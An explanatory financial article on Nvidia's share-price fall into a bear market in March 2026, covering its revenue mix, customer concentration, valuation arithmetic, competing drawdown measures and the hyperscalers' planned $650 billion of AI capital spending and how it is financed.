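# Nvidia's March 2026 bear market and the AI-led fall in technology shares

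## Nvidia, its customers and the market terms needed

On 30 March 2026 shares in Nvidia, the American designer of chips central to the AI boom, closed at $165.17. That was just over 20% below their record close of October 2025, a fall large enough for investors to call it a bear market. Shares in other technology companies with large stakes in AI were also falling, and were leading the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, to its worst quarter since 2022.

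Investors worried that about $650 billion of planned spending on AI might never earn its money back. They were also worried about the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started striking Iran. The fighting disrupted oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. On the morning of 30 March, Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *The humbling of Big Tech's 'Magnificent Seven'* that the war had sped up losses in shares that doubts about AI had already weakened.

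### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which it introduced in 1999 to draw the images in video games. That work mostly consists of doing the same simple calculation for millions of points on a screen. An ordinary processor (a CPU) works through a few tasks at a time, very quickly, while a GPU has thousands of smaller cores that work side by side. This design suits neural networks, the software behind modern AI, because running one means multiplying huge grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. Both training, when a network learns from data, and inference, when people use the finished network, involve this arithmetic.

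Nvidia sells data centres whole computing systems. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) describes its Blackwell generation as a liquid-cooled design that connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The company also sells the networking equipment that links these systems, so that up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work as a single computer. It introduced its programming platform, CUDA, in 2006. More than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and Nvidia's other software tools, and customers who switch to a rival's chips have to adapt programs that often took years to develop. Nvidia outsources manufacturing to TSMC and Samsung, which produce the silicon wafers, and to contractors such as Hon Hai, which assemble the systems.

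AI came to account for most of Nvidia's revenue. The company's fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so it covers nearly the same months as calendar 2025. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre: computing | 39.0 | 102.2 | 162.4 |
| Data centre: networking | 8.6 | 13.0 | 31.4 |
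| Gaming | 10.4 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 |

Data centre sales made up 78% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024 and 90% in fiscal 2026. Gaming revenue grew by half over the same period, but its share of the total fell to about 7%.

### Who buys it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for the $650 billion. People in the industry call them hyperscalers, after the size of the data centres they run. Amazon is a typical example because it rents computing power to other firms through Amazon Web Services.

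According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, hyperscalers supplied slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. That is a little over $31 billion, or about 46% of Nvidia's total revenue. The category may include more than the four companies, though. In a later results release, Nvidia defined its hyperscale customers as the public clouds plus the world's largest consumer internet companies, which would include a firm like Oracle. If the earlier figure used the same definition, the share of the four alone was somewhat lower.

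Two direct customers, firms that buy from Nvidia without a middleman, accounted for 22% and 14% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, together about $78 billion, according to its accounts. A year earlier the three largest accounted for 12%, 11% and 11%. Nvidia does not identify the two customers, and they may not be hyperscalers, because its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, home to many such manufacturers, bought $42.3 billion of its products in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of those sales was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It also estimates that some companies that buy through middlemen each account for 10% or more of its revenue.

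This dependence matters more because most of Nvidia's sales rest on purchase orders that customers can generally cancel, change or delay at little notice and without penalty. Nvidia's own supply-related commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to the end of January (Fortune, 2026), as it lined up parts and factory capacity for demand several quarters away. Nvidia also lists some of its best customers as competitors, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which all have teams designing AI chips.

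Nvidia's revenue would therefore fall quickly if a handful of companies decided to spend less. In late February, concern was growing that companies like Alphabet and Amazon would never recover what they were paying for chips and other equipment (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*).

### The last results before the fall

There was no sign of a cut in the accounts. On 25 February 2026, three days before the first strikes on Iran, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for its fourth quarter, 73% more than a year earlier. For the full year revenue was $215.9 billion, up 65%, and net income was $120.1 billion, or $4.90 per share. (Pre-tax profit included $8.9 billion of gains on shares that Nvidia holds in other companies.)

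Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products. Nvidia's was 75.0% in the fourth quarter, which is unusually high for a hardware company. The full-year margin was lower, at 71.1%, partly because of export limits on the H20, a data-centre chip. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. Demand for the H20 fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations. Without that charge, the full-year margin would have been about 73%.

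Nvidia also told investors to expect revenue of $78.0 billion in the following quarter, give or take 2%, even with no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Analysts had forecast less than $72.3 billion, according to Choe. Revenue came to $81.6 billion, and for the quarter after that Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion, more than double the year before. The share price therefore reached its March low during a long run of rising sales.

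### How a price can fall while profits rise

Investors often split a share price into two parts:

price = expected earnings per share × multiple

The multiple is the price divided by yearly earnings, or the number of dollars that buyers will pay for each dollar of earnings. The equation is therefore true by definition. It is useful because earnings and the multiple can move in opposite directions.

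Nvidia's own figures show this, if past earnings stand in for expected ones. At the end of January 2026 the shares closed at $191.13, according to Convex Trade's price data page, *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*. Earnings over the last four quarters Nvidia had reported by then were $4.03 per share, so the multiple was 47.4. On 30 March the price was $165.17 and earnings over the last four reported quarters were $4.90 per share, so the multiple was 33.7. Earnings had risen 22% and the multiple had fallen 29%, which together lowered the price by about 14%.

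Most professional investors use the forward P/E, which is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. A $160 share with expected earnings of $8 has a forward P/E of 20. Nvidia's own outlook allows a rough estimate. The company projected quarterly revenue of $78.0 billion, which implies earnings of about $1.70 per share after applying its projected margin, costs and tax rate. Four such quarters would bring in about $6.80 per share, giving a forward P/E of about 24 at a share price of $165.17. This assumes no growth after the first quarter, so an analyst who expected growth would have calculated a lower multiple.

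A low forward P/E can mean that a share is cheap, or that investors no longer believe the earnings forecasts and have pushed the price down before analysts revised them. The ratio alone does not show which is true.

What sets the multiple? Much of a company's value lies in profits that are years away, and money that arrives later is worth less today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors mark those future profits down. At 5% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $61 now; at 6% it is worth $56. For a company that pays out all its earnings and grows at a steady rate forever, the effect on the multiple has a simple form:

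multiple = 1 / (discount rate − growth rate)

No real company fits this formula exactly, and Nvidia, which had just grown by 65% in a year, certainly did not. But the formula shows how sensitive a price can be to the discount rate and expected growth. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 5%, the multiple is 1/0.04, or 25. Either raising the discount rate to 10% or lowering growth to 4% reduces the multiple to 20. That cuts the share price by a fifth, even if the forecast for the coming year's earnings stays the same.

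The causes of the March fall are hard to separate because doubt about AI spending and a war that pushes up interest rates can produce the same drop in a share's price. The doubt mainly lowers the growth that investors expect, while the war raises the discount rate.

### Words for falls, indexes and spending

The closing price is the last price of the regular trading day, and an intraday price is any price during the day. A share that drops to $98 at noon and ends the day at $101 has fallen below $100 intraday but has not closed below it, so a claim about a record or a threshold is ambiguous unless it is clear which price is meant.

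A correction is a fall of at least 10% but less than 20% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Nvidia's shares met the bear-market test on 30 March, when they closed at least 20% below their October record close. They later recovered and reached a new high on 6 October 2026, then entered a far deeper bear market. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) showed them down 47.5% by 20 November. The Nasdaq-100, an index heavy with technology companies, "briefly entered bear market territory" the same day, according to Inquisitr's *S&amp;P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The wording suggests an intraday crossing, which would not count if the test uses closing prices.

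The Magnificent Seven are Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla. The group includes all four hyperscalers and Nvidia, which supplies them. Based on the yearly gains Oreskovic lists, a Bloomberg index of the seven more than quadrupled between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. In mid-March 2026 it closed more than 10% below its October record, a fall known as a correction.

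Companies this large have a big effect on the broader market because the S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, the share price times the number of shares. Even at $165.17, Nvidia was worth about $4.0 trillion, and in February Choe described it as the American market's largest stock, with more influence on the index than any other company. An equal-weight index counts every company the same, so if it holds 500 companies, a 20% fall in one of them lowers the index by 0.04%. If that company made up 7% of an index weighted by market value, the same fall would lower the index by 1.4%.

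Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. When Microsoft buys a rack of Nvidia GPUs for its own data centre, the purchase is capex for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia. Microsoft spreads the price over the rack's expected useful life, deducting part of it from profit each year as a charge called depreciation. Servers that cost $30 billion reduce profit by $5 billion a year if they are expected to last six years, or by $10 billion a year if they are expected to last three.

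Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so the full cost of an asset reduces it as soon as the company pays. Because contractors do its manufacturing, Nvidia spent only about $6 billion on capex in fiscal 2026 and had free cash flow of $96.6 billion. A hyperscaler in the middle of a building programme can report a record profit in a year when its free cash flow is shrinking, because most of the depreciation on its new data centres is still to come.

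## How far the share price fell and when it became a bear market

Nvidia's shares peaked on Wednesday 29 October 2025, when they touched a record $212.19 during the session and closed at a record $207.04. They had closed at $186.26 on Friday 24 October and risen in each of the next three sessions. Both records appear in the daily listing on Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and investingLive (2026), a market news site, gives the same prices.

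The 2026 closes in the table come from the price-alert service Stock Alarm. The last two columns show how far each close was below the record close and below the intraday record.

| Date | Close | Below $207.04 | Below $212.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | $207.04 | 0% | 2.4% |
| 5 February 2026 | $171.88 | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 25 February | $195.56 | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 27 February | $177.19 | 14.4% | 16.5% |
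| 11 March | $186.03 | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| 26 March | $171.24 | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| 27 March | $167.52 | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 30 March | $165.17 | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 31 March | $174.40 | 15.8% | 17.8% |

Between October and March, the shares twice came close to a 20% fall and recovered both times. Convex Trade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025* gives their lowest December close as $170.94, which was 17.4% below the record. They climbed back above $190 in January, dropped to $171.88 on 5 February, and then gained 7.9% in one day.

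By 25 February, the day Nvidia reported its fourth-quarter results, its shares were only 5.5% below their record close. They fell 9.4% over the next two sessions despite the strong results, closing at $177.19 on the last trading day before the war began. They rose to $186.03 by 11 March, then fell 11.2% by 30 March in the final decline. The largest daily loss in that decline was 4.2%, on 26 March. On 31 March the shares gained 5.6%, more than recovering the losses of the previous two sessions.

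### When the fall reached 20%

On closing prices, the line for a bear market was 80% of the record close:

$207.04 × 0.80 = $165.63

On Friday 27 March Nvidia closed $1.89 above this line. On Monday 30 March it closed 46 cents below it, and on Tuesday it was well above it again. On this measure Nvidia's March bear market consisted of one close, the only one below the line between the October record and mid-June, going by the monthly lows that Convex Trade lists.

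Someone who measures from the intraday record gets a different line:

$212.19 × 0.80 = $169.75

Nvidia first closed below that level on Friday 27 March, and did so again on Monday 30 March. By this measure, the bear market started one session earlier and lasted for two closes. The fall was larger still, at 22.6%, if measured to the lowest price of 30 March, $164.27, instead of that day's close.

These measures are all valid but easy to confuse. Most published records and fund valuations use closing prices, and an intraday extreme may last only a few seconds. But some people did buy at the intraday high of $212.19, and by the close on 30 March they had lost 22.2%, rather than the 20.2% measured from closing prices.

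The same ambiguity came up in December 2024. Axios (2024) reported that Nvidia had closed at $130.39, over 14% below its intraday high of 21 November. A day earlier, NBC Miami had put the fall at about 11%, measured from the closing high of $148.88. Most of that gap comes from the choice of high, since $130.39 is only 12.4% below $148.88. The choice did not matter much then, because the fall was a correction on either measure, but in March 2026 it changed the date on which the bear market began.

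Rounding can put the start of the bear market even earlier. *NVIDIA stock sinks into a bear market* (2026), a news article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, announced a bear market after the session of 5 February, citing a fall of "roughly 20%" from record highs. Nvidia's close that day was 17.0% below its record close, and even the day's lowest price, $171.03, was only 19.4% below the intraday record, so the shares had not met any version of the test. The article also used technical analysis, which forecasts from patterns in past prices, to point to a further drop to $150. The shares jumped the next day, and their low that spring was $164.27.

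### The $166.21 figure

According to a widely repeated account, Nvidia closed at $166.21, down 21% from a high in November. *The Mag 7 has Taken A Hit This Year* (Nate, 2026), a Market Briefs newsletter article dated 30 March, gives the same price and percentage but does not call the price a close.

Nvidia did not close at $166.21, the price some writers reported as its close. None of the closing prices in Stock Alarm's table, which runs from 20 January to 16 April 2026, matches that figure. The shares did trade at $166.21 on 30 March, when they ranged from $164.27 to $169.45, and that is the only day in the table whose range includes the price. An archived copy of one report with the figure dates from before the market closed that afternoon, so its writer could not have known the closing price. Most likely, the figure was a live quote from mid-session, and other writers then took it for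 the close.

The 21% fall must have been measured from an intraday high in November 2025. For $166.21 to be 21% below the high, after rounding, the high must have been between about $209 and $212. Nvidia's highest close that month was $206.88, and $166.21 is only 19.7% below that.

The shares also trade in dollars in London, where they reached $211.32 on 3 November, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (LON:0R1I)*. A fall from $211.32 to $166.21 is 21.3%, which fits. But London prices are an imperfect guide to New York prices. The highs in the two cities were three cents apart on 29 October and more than $4 apart the next day. November was also the wrong month to measure from, because the record close and the intraday record were both set on 29 October.

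At $166.21, Nvidia was 19.7% below its record close, 58 cents short of the 20% fall that marks a bear market on closing prices. Anyone who declared a bear market at that price was, knowingly or not, measuring from an intraday high. The shares fell further that day and ended it in a bear market on closing prices too.

### What an investor can learn from the 20% label

A percentage fall and the percentage rise that reverses it are different numbers, because the rise starts from a lower price. Nvidia lost $41.87 a share between the two closes. That is 20.2% of $207.04, but it is 25.3% of $165.17, so the shares needed to gain 25.3% to get back to where they had been. In general:

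rise needed = fall / (1 − fall)

The percentage rise needed to undo a fall grows faster than the fall itself. A 50% fall takes a 100% rise to undo, and a 90% fall takes a 900% rise.

The bear-market label adds little information beyond the size of the loss from the peak. The 20% threshold is a round number that investors use by convention, and nothing in Nvidia's business changed between a loss of 19.1% and one of 20.2%. The shares crossed the threshold on 30 March with a fall of 1.4% on the day. *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, a price-history page by yennj12, puts their annualised volatility (the standard deviation of returns) at 36.7% over the year to August 2026, or about 2.3% a day. The fall on 30 March was therefore smaller than the shares' moves on many ordinary days.

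Whether the fall counts as a bear market also depends heavily on the peak used. The record close came after an 11% jump in three sessions. The close on 30 March was 11.3% below $186.26, the price just before that jump, and a fall of that size would count only as a correction.

Nvidia's shares were in a bear market on 30 March, but few shareholders had bought at the peak. Those who bought at the last close of 2025, $186.50, were down 11.4%, and those who bought at the end of March 2025, at $108.38, were still up 52%.

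Investors have no agreed rule for when a bear market ends. If a share is in one only while it is at least 20% below its high, Nvidia's ended on 31 March. Many investors instead count it as a bear market until the price has risen 20% from its low, which for Nvidia meant a close of $198.20. It first closed above that on 15 April. The October record stood until 24 April, when the shares closed at $208.26, according to GMT8 Press' *NVIDIA stock price closed at a record high for the first time* (2026).

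A 20% fall is also less significant for one company than for an index, because gains by some members of an index offset losses by others. On 27 March, when Nvidia was 19.1% below its record, the Nasdaq-100 was a little over 11% below its own October peak, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026). Some of the other largest technology companies had fallen further than Nvidia. Two days later, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait* that Microsoft was down roughly 32% from its peak and Meta about 25%.

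### Nvidia's earlier falls

By Nvidia's own standards the fall was mild. The table compares it with four earlier ones, using closing prices.

| Period | Fall | Rise needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2002 | 89.7% | 873% |
| October to December 2018 | about 52% | about 110% |
| 2021 peak to October 2022 | 66.4% | 197% |
| January to April 2025 | 36.9% | 58% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 20.2% | 25% |

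Nvidia's deepest share price fall since it went public in 1999 came in 2002. An investment of $1,000 in the shares on 3 January that year would have shrunk to about $103 by 9 October, according to Ticker League's *What If You Invested $1,000 in NVIDIA (NVDA)?*

The 2018 figure comes from compounding the monthly losses that yennj12 lists for October (25.0%), November (22.4%) and December (18.3%). Because it uses only month-end prices, it probably understates the fall from peak to trough. The data site StatMuse gives a split-adjusted high of $7.25 and low of $3.09 for that year, a fall of 57% on intraday prices. The fall from the 2021 high to the 2022 low was 69% on intraday prices and 66.4% on closing prices.

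The shares fell from a close of $149.43 in January 2025 to one of $94.31 on 4 April. The percentage loss was nearly twice that of the fall to March 2026, and it took about three months instead of five.

Nvidia's shares also fell in the summer of 2024, when Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Relief rally in Nvidia cannot hide likelihood stock has entered bear market* that the company had lost nearly $800 billion in market value. The fall to 30 March 2026 erased more, about $1 trillion, but only because Nvidia had become much bigger. Percentages are the fairer comparison, because dollar losses make each new fall in a growing company look like the worst yet.

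The deeper fall that began in October 2026 had partly different causes. On 20 November, when the shares completed a seventh straight week of losses, MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributed the losses mainly to Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive and a board investigation into his conduct. Earlier that week, the headline of the German article *Nvidia-Aktie mit -32%* (2026) had asked whether this was now the bear market. It already was, since the article's own prices show a fall of 30.6%, from a record of $243.37 to $168.89.

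The March episode stands out for the 177 days Nvidia went between record closes, from 29 October to 24 April. Kawa, in *Nvidia poised to snap longest run without a record close*, called it the longest such stretch since the AI boom began, which Kawa dates to Nvidia's results of May 2023. The much deeper fall of early 2025 brought a slightly shorter wait for a new record.

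## The $650 billion: who was spending it and how it was paid for

Journalists and analysts calculated the $650 billion total in early February 2026. Over the previous two weeks, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had reported their results, and three of them had given investors forecasts, known as guidance, of their 2026 capex. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 capex | Plan for 2026 | Midpoint | Rise to midpoint |
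|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 131 | about 200 | 200 | 53% |
| Alphabet | 91.4 | 175 to 185 | 180 | 97% |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115 to 135 | 125 | 73% |
| Microsoft | depends on the method | no guidance; pace of 145 a year | 145 | |
| Total | | 635 to 665 | 650 | |

The 2026 plans of Amazon, Meta and Alphabet come from the companies themselves, with Alphabet's taken from its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures* gives Amazon's 2025 figure, and Business Today's *Meta sees 2026 capex surging up to $135 billion* (2026) gives Meta's.

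Microsoft's $145 billion is the weakest part of the sum. Ranasinghe (2026), in *Four Big Techs To Spend $650Bn In 2026 On AI Investments*, described it as an annual run rate, which assumes that spending will continue at its recent pace. Microsoft's capex was about $35 billion in the quarter to September 2025, according to The MSP Summit, and $37.5 billion in the quarter to December. Doubling the total for those two quarters gives $145 billion. Because Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, half of the spending counted as 2026 had happened by the end of 2025. On its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) also told investors to expect lower capex in the following quarter.

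Analysts expected much less, almost $105 billion for the same fiscal year, according to a Bloomberg News article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Microsoft had recorded $72.5 billion in the first half alone, so the analysts were probably leaving out leased assets, which Microsoft includes in its own total, according to Converge Digest. With $105 billion for Microsoft, the four midpoints add up to only $610 billion.

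Not all of the money was for AI. Amazon's $200 billion covers the whole company, including robotics and satellites. In December, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75% of capex at the four companies and Oracle was directly tied to AI. At that rate, the AI part of $650 billion would be a little under $490 billion.

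Even so, the plans were enormous by the standards of other industries. Bloomberg compared them with the 2026 capex of 21 large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railroads, defence contractors and wireless carriers, as well as Exxon Mobil and Walmart. Together the 21 were expected to spend $180 billion, about as much as Alphabet alone.

### Why the rise was 60% or 67%

Reports of the increase over 2025 differ because they use different totals. Ranasinghe's figure of 67% is the increase from $381 billion in 2025 to $635 billion, the low end of the plans. The high end would be an increase of about 75%.

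Bloomberg put the rise in spending from 2025 to 2026 at 60%, and Roytburg was still using that figure in late March. It is consistent with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates' estimate that spending would rise from about $410 billion to $650 billion, which Калак reported in *Big Tech to invest $650B in AI infrastructure in 2026*. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) used a lower 2025 total of $359 billion, which makes the increase 81%.

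The 2025 totals probably differ because they count Microsoft's spending differently. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $295 billion that year, which leaves $64 billion, $86 billion or $115 billion for Microsoft, depending on the total. Microsoft's figure could plausibly vary that much, depending on whether it includes leases and whether the year ends in June or December. Leaving Microsoft out avoids this problem. The other three companies planned to spend between $490 billion and $520 billion in 2026, 66% to 77% more than in 2025.

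### Where a dollar of the money goes

Most of the spending is on equipment inside data centres. Alphabet expected about 60% of its investment to go on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, a similar split to 2025. At Microsoft, roughly two thirds of capex in the December quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs.

The research firm Bernstein estimated in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) that an AI data centre costs about $5.9 million to build for each rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, with $3.4 million going to computing hardware and $2.5 million to physical infrastructure. It put the cost of a data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt (roughly the output of a nuclear reactor) at about $35 billion. Nvidia's own estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought was probably based on later generations of chips.

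Bernstein estimates that GPUs make up about 39% of the total, according to the news digest Briefly. Networking makes up about 13%, according to the blog Techflie (2025). The other large expense is the building, cooling and wiring, which the investment platform Groww puts at less than a third of the cost. Groww puts land and power generation at only a small part. Epoch AI, a research group, adds 7% to 10% to construction costs for liquid cooling and counts electrical substations as a separate capital cost. The electricity a finished data centre uses is a running cost, so it is not part of capex.

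Memory spending is harder to separate because memory comes inside the servers and GPU packages. Microsoft warned in January that rising memory prices would affect its capex, and Meta cited component prices when it later raised its capex range by $10 billion. Some capex growth can therefore come from companies paying more for the same number of machines.

Bernstein's percentages suggest that Nvidia receives at least 39 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre that uses only its GPUs, and up to 52 cents if it also supplies all the networking. The hyperscalers' average must be lower, because they also buy ordinary servers and install AI chips of their own design.

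Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on its share of this spending. Its data-centre revenue was $193.8 billion in fiscal 2026. If hyperscalers supplied half of that, as they did in the last quarter, they paid Nvidia about $97 billion, or between 24% and 27% of what the four companies spent in 2025. The true share is lower if Nvidia counts other firms as hyperscalers, and higher if the four also use Nvidia chips that their partners buy. A reasonable estimate is 25%, and at that rate $650 billion of capex would bring Nvidia about $160 billion.

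This is why Nvidia's investors treat its customers' capex guidance as a forecast of Nvidia's sales. If the four raised their plans by $100 billion and divided the money as before, Nvidia could expect about $25 billion more revenue. On 6 February, the day after Amazon announced its $200 billion plan, Amazon's shares were down more than 7% during the session, while Nvidia's jumped from their February low.

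Some analysts make the same calculation in reverse. Goldman Sachs starts from forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, works out the buildings and power the chips would need, and arrives at total AI capex of $765 billion in 2026. Forecasts of Nvidia's sales and of AI capex are therefore poor evidence for each other, since analysts may have derived one from the other.

### Nvidia's $1 trillion statement

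Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the company's view of demand on 16 March, two weeks before the low, at its GTC developer conference in San Jose. He expected "at least $1 trillion" through 2027 from Blackwell chips and the next generation, Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). In October 2025 he had spoken of $500 billion in orders through 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

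Oreskovic (2026), in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, pointed out that both totals start in 2025. The new total therefore added $500 billion and an extra year in which to sell the chips, so demand had not doubled in five months. Investors took this as weaker growth than they had expected, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026).

The $1 trillion was also partly a forecast. Huang told analysts that week that it combined "strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders", and Nvidia's customers can generally cancel even their purchase orders. But the figure left out some products, including CPUs that Nvidia sells separately and chips based on technology from Groq, a chip designer whose staff and technology Nvidia had acquired in a $20 billion deal.

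Still, the statement implied a lot of growth. Even if all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026 counted towards the $1 trillion, about $806 billion would remain for the next two years, or roughly $400 billion a year. Nvidia's guidance of $78 billion for the quarter then under way works out to $312 billion a year. The hyperscalers' guidance covered only 2026, so it could not confirm the 2027 part.

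### How the companies paid

Each hyperscaler has an older business that produces a lot of cash: advertising at Alphabet and Meta, retail and cloud computing at Amazon, and software at Microsoft. They used this cash first to pay for capex, and the table shows how much remained, in billions of dollars. The figure for Amazon's cash from operations is from EcomCrew's *Amazon Q4 2025 Earnings Surge on AWS Growth and AI Investment*.

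| | Alphabet, 2025 | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, quarter to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 164.7 | 139.5 | 35.8 |
| Capex paid in cash | 91.4 | 128.3 | 29.9 |
| Free cash flow | 73.3 | 11.2 | 5.9 |

Amazon had the least cash to spare in 2025, with 8 cents of each dollar from operations left after capital spending, compared with 45 cents at Alphabet. Its cash from operations grew by 20%, but free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion because purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion, according to Converge Digest.

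The 2026 plans would use up even that. If Amazon's operations brought in the same cash as in 2025, capex of $200 billion would leave it about $60 billion short. Another year of 20% growth in operating cash would still leave a gap of about $33 billion. Alphabet was in a more comfortable position. If its operating cash stayed the same, capex of $180 billion would leave it about $15 billion short, but 9% growth would close the gap. It also held $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities, against long-term debt of $46.5 billion.

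Companies also use free cash flow to pay shareholders. Microsoft paid $12.7 billion in dividends and share repurchases in the December quarter, more than twice its free cash flow. To protect its building programme, a company can cut repurchases before it borrows, though shareholders may not like it.

Amazon borrowed $54 billion in March by selling bonds in the United States and Europe, according to the Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). That was nearly as much as the $60 billion gap.

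Amazon could easily afford the interest. A rate one percentage point higher on its bonds would have cost it an extra $540 million a year, about 0.4% of its 2025 cash from operations. A rise in interest rates therefore threatened Amazon's share price, through the discount rate, much more than its ability to pay for data centres. Smaller companies without such a large existing business had less protection, and many of them were also borrowing. Bloomberg counted at least $200 billion of debt raised by AI-related companies and projects in 2025, and said this was probably an undercount because many deals were private.

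Leases spread the cost over many years. Under a finance lease, a company uses an asset for most of the asset's life and accounts for it much like a purchase made with a loan. Microsoft took on $6.7 billion of these leases in the December quarter, mainly for large data-centre sites. It counts the full value of a leased asset as capex at the start of the lease, while Meta's guidance includes the principal it repays on its leases during the year. If each company leased a $10 billion site and repaid $500 million of principal in the first year, Microsoft would report $10 billion of capex for the site that year and Meta would report $500 million. Alphabet mostly builds its own data centres and occasionally leases them.

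This also makes free cash flow easy to misread. When Microsoft leases more of its new sites, its free cash flow looks better for a while, even though it has committed to the same buildings. In the December quarter, a smaller proportion of leases raised its cash capex and lowered its free cash flow.

Hyperscalers can also rent computing power from other companies. In mid-March Meta signed a $27 billion deal with Nebius, a Dutch "neocloud", or company that specialises in renting out AI computing. In such deals the provider typically buys the chips and raises the money for them, while the customer pays over the length of the contract. Depending on the terms, much of the cost may never appear in the customer's capex. Nvidia still sells the chips, but to a buyer that has far less cash than Meta and relies on Meta's payments to cover its debts.

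## Why investors doubted the spending would pay off

When the Nasdaq-100 fell into a correction on 27 March 2026, Wallstreetcn's *NASDAQ-100 Officially Enters Correction Territory* (2026) attributed the selling to the Iran war and to doubts about the returns on AI spending. Two days later, Roytburg wrote that the spending now seemed to scare investors more than it attracted them. The hyperscalers could afford their data centres but could still lose money on them.

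### How much revenue the spending needs

Suppose the four companies want to earn 10% a year on $650 billion of assets that are worthless at the end of their lives. Each year the assets have to produce as much cash as a bank would collect on a $650 billion loan at 10% interest, repaid in equal instalments:

yearly cash = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the assets last. If they last five years, the result is $171 billion. Revenue has to be higher than that because the companies also pay for electricity, repairs and staff. If 60% of revenue is left after these running costs, they need about $286 billion of extra revenue a year. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

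| Life of the assets | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed a year | Revenue needed if a third of the money buys 30-year assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 149 | 249 | 204 |
| Five years | 171 | 286 | 229 |
| Three years | 261 | 436 | 329 |

The last column accounts for buildings lasting longer than the chips inside them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a letter to shareholders that the company's data centres last more than 30 years and its chips, servers and networking gear five to six. The one-third share comes from Microsoft, which spent about a third of its capital expenditure on long-lived assets in the December quarter.

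The table also counts all the capex as AI spending. If only 75% of it was for AI, every figure falls by a quarter, and the revenue needed with five-year chips and 30-year buildings is about $172 billion.

Other simplifications understate the revenue needed. The calculation leaves out tax and the months when a half-built data centre earns nothing, and covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent $650 billion every year on assets that lasted five years, they would have five years' worth of assets in use at once and would need about $1.4 trillion of revenue a year.

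Cloud revenue is the best available figure to compare with the spending, because three of the four companies earn money directly from their data centres by renting out computers. The table shows annual run rates (a quarter's revenue times four) for the December 2025 quarter, in billions of dollars, from the companies' own reports.

| | Run rate | Growth over the year | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
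| Microsoft Cloud | 206 | 26% | 43 |
| Amazon Web Services | 142 | 24% | 27 |
| Google Cloud | over 70 | 48% | 23 |
| Total | 418 | about 29% | 93 |

The $93 billion of added revenue was about a third of $286 billion and a little over half of $172 billion. Much of it was unrelated to AI, because Microsoft's total includes subscriptions to its office software. Jassy said Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an AI revenue run rate of just over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about a tenth of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI start-ups, each reportedly had a run rate near $30 billion. Adding their revenue to the cloud figures would count some dollars twice, because both companies spend heavily to rent computers from the hyperscalers.

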